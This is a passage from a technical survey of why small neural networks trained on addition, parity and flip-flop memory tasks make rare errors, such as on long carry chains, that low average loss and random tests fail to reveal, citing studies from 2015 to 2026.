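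In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started their searches from networks that were already exact. On a task with one type of bracket, the search ended with a test loss 0.1% above the best possible under minimum description length (MDL), 7.5% above it under L1, 10.7% under L2, and 15.1% with no penalty on the weights.

MDL can also discard a correct rule. On a harder task with two types of bracket, Abudy and colleagues started from an exact network that took 579 bits to describe. The search replaced it with a 327-bit network that needed only about 9 more bits to encode the training data. The shorter network had the better MDL score, but its test loss was 2% above the best possible, so it was no longer exact. Favoring short descriptions therefore helps with long carries, where the general rule is also the short one,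 but hurts when a rare class needs special treatment that takes more bits to describe than it saves on the training data.

More data can reverse that trade. With 20,000 training strings for the same kind of task, Lan and colleagues' exact hand-built network scored better than the one their search found, so the search had missed a better solution. Good networks are hard to find in practice under MDL because the description length doesn't change smoothly with the parameters, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly.

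### Exact learning from the steps of a computation

Another remedy is to show the learner how to compute the answer. A carry across 20 columns is rare among random sums, but each of its steps also occurs in short sums. Earlier transformers trained only on the answers to logic problems had fallen to chance when tested on problems from a different generator. György and colleagues trained a transformer to write out each deduction. It scored 100% on problems from the generator used in training and 99.9% on problems from a different one, so it still made some errors.

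*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that training on examples can produce exactly correct results under idealized conditions. The training examples are small rules about a few bits, such as how to combine two digits or pass on a carry. The network applies these rules repeatedly, and its outputs are rounded to 0 or 1 after each step. For addition, 40 examples cover the more than one million possible pairs of 10-bit numbers. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and shows that averaging the outputs of enough of them, trained independently, gives the correct result on every input with high probability.

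This doesn't conflict with the theorem on random examples, because the teacher has already divided the algorithm into its rules. Back de Luca and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs direct access to those rules and that longer numbers require retraining. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) extends the approach to algorithms on graphs, again for infinitely wide networks.

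In *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, Papazov and Flammarion (2025) study a teacher who shows the learner less, revealing each action but not the memory behind it. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify every computable function from inputs and outputs alone, even if it eventually sees every input. Papazov and Flammarion show that a learner can do so if it also sees the actions. They also prove that inputs and outputs alone eventually suffice for all functions computable in polynomial time, which include addition. But there is no limit on how many examples this may take, and the learner may never know that it has found the right function.

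In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) put the idea into practice by training small networks to imitate a program that does school arithmetic. The networks move around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. For binary addition, they were trained on 25 recorded calculations with numbers of at most three digits. Several of them passed every test up to 5,000 digits, the longest length tested. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made up entirely of ones takes about 50 million consecutive correct actions.

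The training data did not determine this result. Papazov and colleagues constructed a wrong program that takes exactly the right actions on all numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on some longer ones, so no amount of data from such short sums could distinguish it from the correct program. Yet in five of six configurations with enough capacity for the wrong program, gradient descent produced a network that reached the 5,000-digit limit. The correct program has 11 internal states and the wrong one has 14, so a preference for compact rules would explain the outcome, but the researchers do not settle the cause. The outcome was also not fully reliable, since success varied with the training schedule and one version of the network could not fit even small sets of decimal examples.

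A network that passes at 5,000 digits may still fail at 5,001. Papazov and colleagues show that no general procedure can take two programs of this kind and calculate a length at which testing can safely stop. They therefore extracted explicit programs from the trained networks. GPT-6 Astra wrote proofs, which the researchers checked, that these programs correctly add and multiply numbers of any length in both binary and decimal. The guarantee extends to the networks themselves only if the networks' internal values keep following the extracted program on every input, and the evidence for that assumption still comes from a finite number of tests.

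## Long carries in networks trained on arithmetic

The Neural GPU once seemed to have learned binary addition for numbers of any length. In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) trained it on numbers of up to 20 bits and tested it on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. It got every bit of every test answer right. An LSTM with the same training solved 73% of 25-bit sums and none of the 100-bit ones.

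The Neural GPU's design suits addition. It writes its input into a strip of cells, then applies the same learned update rule to all the cells at once in each round. A cell's new values depend only on its own old values and those of nearby cells. The number of rounds grows with the length of the input, so there are enough rounds for a carry to cross the whole sum, however long the numbers are.

Two things weaken the result. The network came from the best of 729 training runs with different settings and random seeds (the numbers that fix a network's starting parameters and the order of its data), and only a few of those runs produced a network that made no errors at 2,000 bits. Also, if the test numbers were random, as the training numbers were, the test contained few long carries. The longest carry chain in a random 2,000-bit sum averages a little over ten columns, and only about one sum in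 1,000 has a chain of 20 or more. A network that lost every carry after 20 columns could easily get a perfect score on a few hundred of these sums.

### How far the Neural GPU could carry

A year later, Price and colleagues tested Neural GPUs on the sums that random sampling leaves out. Their networks solved over 99% of random sums much longer than any in training, even though one wrong digit in a 100-digit answer counted as a failure. On sums built to need a long carry, the binary adders typically failed once the carry had to travel more than about 20 columns, and most decimal adders became unreliable after 6.

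Carries that reach these limits are about one in a million in both bases, since a carry travels 20 columns in binary with probability 2^-20 and 6 columns in decimal with probability 10^-6. This suggests that the limit depends on how often a carry of that length occurs in the training data rather than on the distance itself. Kaiser and Sutskever used 10,000 random sums for each length. A decimal training set built the same way, with numbers of up to 20 digits, would contain about five carries that pass through at least five columns summing to 9 and, on average, less than one that passes through six.

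A rule that looks back six columns gets only about one random 100-digit sum in 24,000 wrong.

Price and colleagues then trained a decimal adder with 1,121 different seeds. For each network, they recorded how long a carry had to be before the error rate passed 50%. This length was between 7 and 9 columns for 94% of the networks and at least 33 columns for nearly all the rest (5.5%). It reached 52 columns for about 1% of the networks and 112 for the best one.

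The successful networks had probably learned something close to a carrying step that they could repeat, because networks that had only learned to carry as far as their 20-digit training numbers allowed should not have reached 33. Even the successful networks failed eventually, and training more networks and keeping the best is not a practical way to reach exactness. Price and colleagues estimated that finding a network that carries across 1,000 columns would take about 200 million runs. A power law drawn through the figures above gives a few million, which is still far too many.

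They also included sums with long carries in the training data. The networks then usually handled carries of 20 columns, the most that 20-digit numbers allow, but not carries of 30.

One multiplication network tested by Price and colleagues made errors on fewer than 1% of random pairs of 100-digit numbers. It correctly multiplied 2 by 2, but when they wrote each 2 with 99 zeros in front of it, the network put a block of stray digits in the middle of the answer. One of their networks failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits written this way. These products are easy, but only one in 10^198 random pairs of 100-digit numbers has this form.

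Networks with different seeds failed on different products of this kind, so averaging the outputs of several networks removes these errors. The long-carry errors remain because all the networks made them.

Freivalds and Liepins (2017) made the Neural GPU much more reliable in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*. They trained five networks to multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits, and all five got about 99% or more of the output bits right on 200-bit numbers. Yet most of the networks still made a few mistakes on short inputs, sometimes on examples from the training set. Freivalds and Liepins did not know why. A lack of training examples can't explain the mistakes on inputs that were in the training set.

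### A transformer that uses three columns

Most of this research now uses transformers instead of the Neural GPU. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) worked out how a very small transformer adds, and used what they found to predict where it would fail.

The network had one layer with three *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that move information from one position in the text to another. A *feed-forward* part then processes what the heads gather. It read a question such as 54321+77779= and wrote the answer from left to right, calculating each digit separately, one step before writing it.

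For the thousands digit, the three heads do the following:

- One head takes the tens column and determines whether its two digits generate a carry. There are two possible results.
- Another head takes the hundreds column and determines whether its digits generate a carry, sum to exactly 9, or do neither. There are three possible results.
- The remaining head adds the two digits in the thousands column and keeps only the last digit of the total. There are ten possible results.

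This gives 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 combinations, and the feed-forward part turns each one into an answer digit. Quirke and Barez think the feed-forward part works as a lookup table, though they did not prove this. In effect, it adds 1 to the thousands column either when the hundreds column generates a carry or when the hundreds column sums to 9 and the tens column generates a carry.

Quirke and Barez tested the role of each head by replacing its output with its average value. On questions without carries, doing this to the head that adds the digits raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing it to either of the other heads raised the loss only to 0.08.

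The network can therefore handle a carry that passes through one column that sums to 9. In 45 + 55, for example, the units generate a carry and the tens sum to 9, and the hundreds digit depends only on those two columns. In 445 + 555, the carry has to pass through two such columns, so the thousands digit depends on the units, which are three columns away, and no head supplies that information. The tens and hundreds both sum to 9, so neither generates a carry by itself, and the procedure writes 0 in the thousands place. The other digits are correctly 0, so the procedure, followed literally, gives 445 + 555 = 0.

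This network gets long carries wrong because it computes each digit separately, from only three columns, and passes nothing from one column to the next. A person adding from right to left passes the carry along, so they need to remember only one carry at a time.

Quirke and Barez predicted from this analysis that longer cascades would fail, and tested this by measuring the loss separately for each kind of carrying. The loss was low on sums like 45 + 55 and high on sums like 445 + 555. A shortage of examples probably wasn't the cause, because they had already made such cascades more common in the training data. They suggest that one layer lacks the time and computing capacity to handle both the common carries and the rare cascades, so training favoured the common ones. Later two-layer networks mostly overcame the problem.

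### Checking the error rate

Under this mechanism, an error requires a column that generates a carry, followed by two columns that each sum to 9. In a five-digit sum, this pattern can begin in any of the three rightmost columns. Each case has probability 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0045, and no two can occur together, so the rule fails on at most 1.35% of random sums.

*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports 99% accuracy for the one-layer network, an error rate of about 1%. The difference could come from rounding or from the two leading digits of the answer, which the network calculates by a more accurate method that Quirke and Barez did not work out. If that method never failed, only cascades that start in the units column would cause errors, and the error rate would be 0.45%.

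The agreement is only rough evidence, though, because most of the loss that Quirke and Barez report comes from a digit that long cascades can't affect. The tens digit, which depends only on the tens and the units, had a loss of 0.046, about three quarters of the total over all six digits. Anyone using the loss to look for the network's weak point would therefore have studied that digit. Long cascades cause errors in the three leading digits, where the losses add up to less than 0.005. Each wrong digit has a loss of at least 0.69 nats, so at most about 0.7% of questions can have errors there. Cascades may therefore explain only part of the 1%.

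One published example also doesn't fit the three-column procedure. Quirke and colleagues write that the one-layer network answers 555 + 446 with 901 instead of 1,001. The three-column procedure would get the hundreds digit right but miss the thousands digit, so its answer would be 1. A rule that looks back only one column would answer 901, but it would also fail on about 17% of random five-digit sums, far too many for a network with 99% accuracy.

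### Longer numbers or longer carries

Longer numbers contain more carries, so the carries in the failed 20-digit sums in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* don't show that carrying caused the failures. Other results from the same experiment are evidence that carrying was not the main cause.

The network was trained on numbers of up to five digits and solved 57% of the 20-digit sums. Once a sum had three carries, two of them in a row, more carries or longer runs did not affect accuracy. A network that can look back only a limited number of columns should do worse as the runs get longer. It should also fail much less often than this one did, since looking back two columns is enough for about 92% of random 20-digit sums. The wrong digits were mostly the first and second of the answer, which suggests a problem with position.

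A further test removed carries from the task by having networks add each column and drop any carry, so that 99 and 35 give 24. Transformers with a separate learned label for each position still failed on numbers longer than those in training, which shows that length alone was enough to make these networks fail.

*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion with a different transformer, which trained on numbers of up to 40 digits, wrote the units digit first, and had markers to match digits with the same place value. The best runs solved more than 98% of 100-digit sums. Errors were about equally common with and without a carry. Excluding two runs that failed almost completely, over 90% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. Ten runs with different starting parameters all reached nearly zero training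 loss and perfect scores on numbers of the training lengths, but their scores on 100-digit numbers varied widely.

This is good evidence that ordinary carries did not cause the errors, but little can be concluded from it about very long carries, which random decimal sums seldom contain.

Separating the two causes requires keeping the length fixed and changing only the carry. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) did this in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, using transformers that also had markers for matching digits. Their "easy" test used random numbers, while their "hard" test used sums with the longest carry possible at that length, such as 381 + 619 = 1,000. On the easy test, the transformers could add numbers longer than those in training, whether they wrote the leading digit or the units digit first.

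On the hard test, most networks that wrote the units first solved 50-digit sums perfectly once their training numbers were longer than about 40 digits, but networks that wrote the leading digit first showed no ability to add numbers longer than those in training. Writing the units first reduces a long carry to a series of small steps. The long carry was clearly the cause of the failures here, and random tests had not revealed it at all.

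### Adders small enough to test on every input

All of these tests used samples of the possible sums. Zhechev and Walas (2026), in *NCPU*, trained adders small enough to test on every pair of inputs. Like the Neural GPU, their networks repeatedly apply one learned local rule, here to a two-dimensional grid of cells. The input bits are patches of cells on the left of the grid, and the answer appears in patches on the right.

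The carry moves through this grid as a visible wave, and each additional column in the chain delays the answer by about 3.5 steps. In each of three networks, Zhechev and Walas also found one hidden channel (one of the 16 values stored in each cell) that mattered mainly for carries. When they set this channel to zero in one of the eight-bit adders, 90% of the sums without a carry stayed correct, but only 18% of those with a carry chain of three or more columns did. When they did the same in the other two networks, none of the sums with such chains stayed correct.

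Of 13 four-bit adders, 11 got all 256 possible pairs of numbers right and the other two got one pair wrong each. The two eight-bit adders got 7 and 6 of the 65,536 possible pairs wrong. A test on 1,000 random pairs would miss all 7 of the first one's errors about 90% of the time.

Zhechev and Walas do not list the failing pairs or describe anything they have in common, so it is unknown whether these last errors form a class. The counts rule out the most obvious class, the pairs whose carry crosses all eight columns. Such a carry requires 1 + 1 in the rightmost column and 0 + 1 or 1 + 0 in every other column, which gives 2^7 = 128 pairs. An adder that always failed on these carries would get 128 pairs wrong, not 6 or 7. In the four-bit adders, the equivalent class has eight pairs, and no network failed on more than one pair. Slow carries are also an unlikely explanation, because even a chain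 of eight columns settled within about 35 steps, and Zhechev and Walas read the answers at step 128.

The errors may not be repeatable. At each step, the network updates each cell with a probability of one half, so two runs on the same pair can develop differently. If the exhaustive tests kept this randomness, a second run might fail on different pairs. When Zhechev and Walas required the answer to be right at every step from 64 to 128, three more eight-bit pairs failed. These errors count as sporadic for now, but running the test several times and listing the failures would show whether a more specific description fits.

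Some of the adders also lose accuracy when they run longer than the 64 to 128 steps used in training. When Zhechev and Walas let four of them run longer, three had lost most of their correct answers by step 256. Testing every pair at step 128 does not reveal this failure, because it does not check the answers at later steps.

### The same failure from different causes

The Neural GPU, the one-layer transformer and the transformers that wrote the leading digit first all failed when a carry had to travel too far. These errors are systematic, but some were harder to detect than others. A few hundred random sums would probably have revealed the one-layer transformer's errors, while the usual Neural GPU could have answered thousands correctly.

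The way networks learn may explain why this failure keeps appearing. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers below 1,000. The networks learned the thousands digit of the answer first and the units last, even when they had to write the units first. Zhao and colleagues argue that training picks up the strongest correlations in the data first, rather than following the steps of the school method. When they replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, the networks failed to learn the lower digits and mostly did little better than guessing.

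In random decimal sums, each further column a network checks for a carry prevents only a tenth as many errors as the one before. If training follows the strongest correlations, the pressure to check more columns weakens with each one added, and a network can easily end up checking only a few.

The failures still have different causes, which affects how to fix them. The Neural GPU carried much further than usual with a few random seeds, so its limit came from the data and from chance in training. The one-layer transformer failed even with extra cascades in its training data, which suggests that its design was the cause. For the transformers that wrote the leading digit first, the cause was the order of the digits. In the two studies of longer numbers, position was a bigger problem than carrying.

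No one knows what causes the errors that Freivalds and Liepins found on short inputs, or the few that remain in the eight-bit adders. The adders' errors are harder to explain, because the adders do carry across all eight columns.

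## Parity, one-bit memory and other tasks that depend on history

Addition requires remembering one bit, the carry. A column whose digits sum to 9 leaves the carry unchanged, and any other column sets it regardless of its previous value. If networks drop long carries because they are bad at remembering a bit over many steps that don't change it, they should also fail on non-arithmetic tasks that require the same kind of memory.

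### The flip-flop task

Liu and colleagues reduced the problem to that one bit. Each of their strings has 512 symbols, arranged in pairs of an instruction and a bit. "Write 1" stores a 1, and "ignore 0" changes nothing. After "read", the network must output the bit from the most recent write. For "write 1, ignore 0, ignore 0, read", the answer is 1.

The first instruction is always a write and the last is always a read. In the training strings, each instruction in between is a write with probability 0.1, a read with probability 0.1 and an ignore with probability 0.8, so long gaps between writes are rare.

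Besides an ordinary test set, Liu and colleagues made two others from kinds of string that are rare in training.

| Test set | Share of "ignore" | Strings | Reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 1,000 | 26,508 |
| Sparse | 98% | 100,000 | 353,875 |
| Dense | 10% | 3,000 | 345,781 |

The sparse strings contain many long gaps. In the dense strings the stored bit changes often, but the network never has to keep it for long.

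Apart from a few runs with only two layers or badly chosen settings, the transformers finished training with no errors at all on the ordinary set. On the sparse and dense sets they made errors at rates that varied widely between random seeds. The rates also rose and fell within a single training run, even while the ordinary score stayed flat. (A network that errs once in 100,000 reads would still get a perfect ordinary score about 77% of the time.)

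An LSTM with one layer and 133,000 parameters made no errors on the rare strings in any of 100 runs. It needed 500 training steps, compared with 10,000 for the standard transformer, which had 19 million parameters. The likely reason is that an LSTM updates its memory one symbol at a time, so it handles a long gap by repeating the same step it uses in a short one. A transformer has to pick out the latest write from the whole string. Liu and colleagues note that recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM, might still fail over much longer gaps.

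For now, the transformers' errors count as sporadic. The transformers were not simply looking back a fixed distance, as the limited addition rules do. A network with a short window would have to guess on most sparse reads, but the transformers got most of those right. They also made errors on dense strings, which such a network would handle without trouble. The errors did not cluster at any particular distance between the write and the read.

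### What reduced the errors

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers, most of them to look for a remedy. More training steps and up to ten times as much data from the same distribution reduced errors on sparse strings but increased them on dense ones. Network size had no consistent effect.

Training on an equal mixture of ordinary, sparse and dense strings helped orders of magnitude more. Liu and colleagues found no errors in 6 of 25 runs. The other 19 networks still made errors, although about two thirds of their training strings were of the rare sparse and dense kinds.

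The researchers also tried to change how the transformers use *attention*. An attention head gives every earlier position a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the information at those positions. To answer a read reliably, a head should put almost all its weight on the latest write, but the trained heads often spread it out. Penalizing spread-out weights during training cut the errors about tenfold. Some errors remained, partly because the heads trained this way sometimes put nearly all their weight on the wrong write, such as one near the start of the string.

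Newer kinds of attention may do better. *PaTH Attention* (2025) proves that two layers of its design can solve the flip-flop task on strings of up to n symbols with accuracy above 1 − 1/n^100. But two ordinary transformer layers can represent a perfect solution, so such a proof doesn't show whether training will find one.

### Why parity is hard for attention

Parity also needs only one bit of memory, and each 1 in the string flips that bit. Unlike a write, a flip doesn't erase the effect of earlier bits, so the final answer depends on every bit in the string.

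The *sensitivity* of a rule on a given string is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped individually. The parity of n bits has sensitivity n on every string. The rule "report the first bit" has sensitivity 1, and "are there more ones than zeros?" has an average sensitivity of roughly the square root of n.

High sensitivity is hard to achieve with attention because the weights must add up to 1. Each weight is proportional to the exponential of a score. If all the scores lie between −B and B, none of the n positions can receive more than e^(2B)/n of the total weight. With B = 1 and 1,000 positions, that is 0.74%, so flipping one bit barely changes the average. In 2020, Michael Hahn proved more generally that in a transformer without *layer normalization*, a step that rescales the values at each position, flipping one bit changes the output at any other position by an amount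 that shrinks like 1/n.

Changing any one bit of a string reverses its parity. A network whose output barely changes when one bit of a long string changes must therefore give nearly the same probabilities to two strings with opposite answers. Its cross-entropy loss on long strings can't average much less than 0.69 nats, the loss from giving each answer a probability of one half, so this failure is plainly visible in the average loss.

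Layer normalization can magnify tiny differences, which makes parity possible again. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, construct a three-layer transformer that recognizes parity at every length with the same parameters. Training doesn't find solutions like this for long strings, and Hahn and Rofin (2024) offer a reason in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* They prove that if a transformer's sensitivity grows in proportion to the length of the input, then on long enough inputs even tiny random changes to its parameters alter its answers, because they disturb the magnification. To learn such a solution, gradient descent therefore has to reach a very small region of parameter space.

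Hahn and Rofin tested this on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Brittleness rose steadily with length for parity and hardly at all for the other rules they tried. In networks that learned 25-bit parity, brittleness jumped when the loss fell to zero. It stayed low even at lengths of around 300 when the network wrote down the running parity after each bit, since each step then depends only on the previous result and the next bit. The theorem is about very long inputs and doesn't describe the course of training, so much of the evidence at ordinary lengths comes from the experiments.

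In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin generated random rules on 10 bits, trained transformers on some of the 1,024 possible strings and had them label the rest. The rules completed by the transformers were less sensitive than the true ones, and the gap was larger with fewer training examples. Errors were unavoidable because no learner could have predicted the missing labels of a random rule, but these errors consistently made the rules less sensitive. This is closely related to the preference for low-degree formulas, because rules of low degree also have low average sensitivity.

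Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that, at every sufficiently large input length, a transformer with random parameters almost surely has some strings on which flipping any single bit leaves its answer unchanged. Flipping a bit always changes parity, so for each of these strings the network must be wrong either on the string itself or on all the strings one flip away. Kövér and colleagues conclude that transformers can't learn parity for inputs of unlimited length. However, the number of such strings they guarantee grows only like a power of the length, while the total number of strings doubles with every added bit, so the theorem doesn't show that errors are common. It also covers the rule "report the first bit", which transformers learn well at ordinary lengths.

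Sensitivity explains long carries less well than it explains parity. When two random binary numbers are added, the final carry has an average sensitivity of less than 2, however long the numbers are, because a distant digit matters only if every column in between passes the carry on. A rule that uses only the 20 most significant columns has an average sensitivity about two millionths lower, so a preference for low average sensitivity would hardly distinguish it from the correct rule. Individual sums with long carries can still be very sensitive. For example, if every column contains a 0 and a 1, changing any 0 to a 1 changes the final carry.

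### Rare subtasks and a smooth average

A low average loss can't easily hide errors when a network learns a single parity of random bits, but it can when the network has to learn many parities and needs some of them only rarely.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on 500 such subtasks at once. Each input had 100 random bits and a marker that identified the subtask, and the answer was the parity of three bits assigned to that subtask. The frequency of the subtask ranked i was proportional to i^−1.4, so the most common subtask made up about a third of all inputs and the rarest about 1 in 17,000.

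The average loss fell smoothly throughout training, but the loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped quickly, generally later for rarer subtasks. The time needed to learn a subtask was proportional to its frequency raised to the power −0.81, so a subtask ten times rarer took about six and a half times as long.

Near the end of this process, the average loss can be low even if many rare subtasks remain unlearned. A network that has mastered the 400 most common subtasks but guesses on the other 100, a fifth of the total, has an average loss of only about 0.005 nats and gets about one answer in 300 wrong. If it guesses only on the rarest subtask, its average loss is 0.00004 nats.

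Relying on the average loss can even cause such gaps. Michaud and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on a fixed set of examples and recorded each network's performance when its average test loss was lowest. The networks had not yet learned some rare subtasks at that point, and would have learned more of them with more training.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that the rate of progress depends on the settings of the optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters, as well as on frequency. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) derives an approximate rule in which the time to learn a computation is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency. In its test with 64 two-bit parities of similar difficulty, the more frequent ones were usually learned first (a rank correlation of −0.80).

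Minniti and colleagues also studied tasks that combine two parities, where the answer is 0 only if both parities are 1. A network that has learned only one parity can predict the answer exactly when that parity is 0, but when it is 1 both answers are equally likely, so its loss should average half a bit. On one such task, the loss did level off near that value before the network learned the second parity.

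Other recent parity experiments found failures that are easy to see. In *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a network trained on 2,400 examples of an 18-bit parity got 99.3% of its training examples right but only 53.7% of new ones. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) trained hundreds of networks on parity with noisy inputs, and their final accuracies formed two separate clusters instead of lying just below 100%.

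None of these 2025 and 2026 parity studies reports a network that has near-zero average loss after training but is wrong on a rare class of strings. The multitask experiments come closest, but their rare classes are separate subtasks that the experimenters defined and labeled, and longer training often fixes the errors on them.

### One wrong symbol in a long answer

Averaging the loss over the symbols of a single answer can also hide an error. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) study transformers that copy strings of bits. They prove that if a transformer of a common type confidently copies strings of zeros of any length, then at every sufficiently great length there is another string that it copies wrongly, with an average loss per symbol almost as low as for the zeros.

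The test case is a string of zeros with a 1 at the end. As the string grows, the final 1 has less and less effect on the network's internal values, and the network tends to write a 0 in its place. If the loss on that symbol is 10 nats and the answer is 1,000 bits long, the error adds only 0.01 nats to the average loss per bit.

Training has trouble correcting this because the gradient from the miscopied string also shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer. The network may therefore learn very little from a rare string even when it appears in the training data. Veličković and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in a small transformer trained on strings of up to 16 bits and, less clearly, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. The proof doesn't give the length at which the errors begin.

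### A recurrent network that loses the bit

Although the LSTM made no errors on the flip-flop task, *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) found a failure similar to the transformers' in small recurrent networks, on a task that contains a flip-flop.

In each round, the network reads a board of four records, each placing a weight in one of five slots. Only the total in the first slot matters. A high total switches a hidden mode on, a low total switches it off, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. The network has to predict whether this total will be low, middling or high on the next board. The correct probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 when the mode is off, and 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 when it is on.

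Tsiokos measured the networks' average *divergence*, the amount by which their loss exceeds a perfect predictor's. Across 60,000 predictions, it was 0.00030, 0.00007 and 0.00021 bits for three networks trained with different seeds. A predictor that is given the current board but not the history has a divergence of 0.0135 bits.

He then constructed 576 histories, each with one low or high board followed by up to eight middling ones. On its worst history, each network's probabilities were off by about 0.25, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences from the correct ones. This equals the distance between the correct probabilities for the two modes, so it is the error a network would make if it had the mode completely wrong. The predictor that ignores history is never off by more than 0.19.

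The average loss can be low despite the large error because such histories are rare. Predicting for the wrong mode adds 0.25 bits to the loss, so with an average of 0.00007 bits it can happen at most once in about 3,500 predictions. The probability of eight middling boards in a row is about 1 in 65,000.

Tsiokos tried several changes to find the cause, and in later experiments he added long histories to the training data. The errors on such histories were smaller, but he had also changed other parts of the training. None of the nine networks trained this way on the boards alone kept its largest error within his limit of 0.02. He examined 42 histories on which they exceeded that limit. In 20 cases the network had misread the current board, in 3 it had failed to update or keep the mode properly, and the other 19 remain unexplained.

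He also supplied the exact slot totals, so the networks no longer had to add. When each possible total had its own input, the three networks misread 0, 0 and 2 of the 24,435 possible boards. When he gave the totals as fractions, the networks misread 317, 121 and 10. Because the networks trained on the same boards in both cases, missing examples can't explain the difference.

This is a small study by a single author, with one family of tasks, networks of about 40,000 parameters and three seeds per condition. It is good evidence that a network can have a very low average loss and still make a large error on a particular history, but we can't infer from it how often this happens in other networks.

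### Telling the causes apart

The simplest explanation for errors on rare classes is that those classes produce too few gradient updates. The multitask experiments support this explanation, because networks learned the frequent parities first. The large improvement from training on rare flip-flop strings also supports it. But a shortage of updates doesn't explain why LSTMs solved the flip-flop task after seeing far fewer of those strings, or why 19 of 25 transformers still made errors after training on many of them.

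A preference for insensitive rules should produce errors mainly on strings where many small changes would alter the answer. Sparse flip-flop strings are like this, because turning any of the many ignores after the last write into a new write could change the answer. But the transformers also failed on dense strings, where fewer changes would alter the answer because only the last few instructions matter.

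Diluted attention should cause more errors as strings get longer, even if the share of rare cases in training stays the same. It would explain why LSTMs did so well and why sharper attention helped, but it can't explain the heads that attended confidently to the wrong write. It also doesn't apply to Tsiokos's networks, which don't use attention.

These causes probably act together, and separating them would take a controlled experiment. One could train transformers and LSTMs on flip-flop strings of several lengths, with the same number of long gaps in each training set. If a shortage of updates alone explains the errors, they should disappear at about the same number of examples whatever the string length. If the transformers need more examples as the strings get longer and the LSTMs don't, dilution is the better explanation. To test for a preference against sensitive rules, one could add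 two equally rare subtasks to strings of the same length, one to output the first bit and the other to output the parity of ten bits. Parity is harder for other reasons too, so this test would also need the LSTMs for comparison.

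## Whether more data, better formats or larger models remove the errors

Drawing more random sums is a very slow way to teach a network long carries. In decimal, each extra column a carry must cross makes the case ten times rarer. In Michaud and colleagues' parity experiment, a subtask ten times rarer took about six and a half times as long to learn. If carries followed the same rule, learning to carry across ten columns would take about three million times as long as across two. People who want a network to get long carries right therefore add rare cases on purpose, change how the numbers are written, or use a larger network.

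### Adders with a second layer

Adding rare cases to the training data doesn't always remove the errors. Quirke and Barez trained their one-layer adder on extra examples of cascading carries, and it still couldn't handle them. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) kept the extra examples and added a second layer. The smallest design they found that got more than 99.999% of its answers right had two layers with three attention heads each.

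The algorithm found in these networks first sorts every column into one of three types: a definite carry (digits that sum to 10 or more), no carry (8 or less) or a possible carry (exactly 9). The network then works from right to left, changing each possible carry to a definite one if the column to its right sends a carry. In 44,444 + 55,556, the units sum to 10 and the other four columns sum to 9. The carry from the units makes the tens a definite carry, which then does the same to the hundreds, and so on up to the leading 1 of 100,000.

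One five-digit network starts this work while it is still reading the second number. It classifies the hundreds column when it reaches the hundreds digit and the tens column when it reaches the tens digit. At the units digit, it combines the tens with the units. At the equals sign, it brings in the two remaining columns and produces the first digit of the answer.

Two earlier guesses about the algorithm had failed their tests. For this one, the outputs of several attention heads fell into separate clusters for the three column types, and disabling a component caused errors in the answer digits it should affect if the guess is right. A Python version of the algorithm added a million pairs of numbers without an error. The evidence is weaker for the combining step, which long carries depend on. Quirke and colleagues think the feed-forward layers do most of the combining, but the clustering method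 only covered attention heads, so they partly inferred what the feed-forward layers contribute.

The first five-digit network finished training with a loss of about 2.3 × 10^-8. It was trained on batches of 64 questions, and a single wrong digit would have pushed a batch's loss above 0.001, so the last batches probably contained no errors.

### What a million test questions cover

Quirke and colleagues report how many questions each network got wrong per million. They don't say how they drew the questions, but they probably drew them at random, or close to it. The one-layer adder failed on 12,621 per million, and the three-column procedure should fail on at most 13,500 per million random sums. If even a tenth of the test questions had been long cascades, the one-layer adder would have failed about ten times as often.

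That makes the test much stronger for short numbers than for long ones. A carry passes through all n columns of a random n-digit sum with probability 0.45 × 10^-(n−1), which is 4.5 × 10^-5 (0.0045%) for five columns and 4.5 × 10^-10 for ten. Quirke and colleagues give 0.002% for five columns, about half the correct figure for uniformly random digits.

| Digits | Final training loss | Failures per million | Full-length carries expected in a million random sums |
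|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 × 10^-9 | 0 | 45 |
| 6 | 2 × 10^-9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 3 × 10^-9 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 7 × 10^-9 | 0 | 0.00045 |
| 12 | 5 × 10^-9 | 3 | 0.0000045 |
| 14 | 5.5 × 10^-6 | 199 | 0.000000045 |

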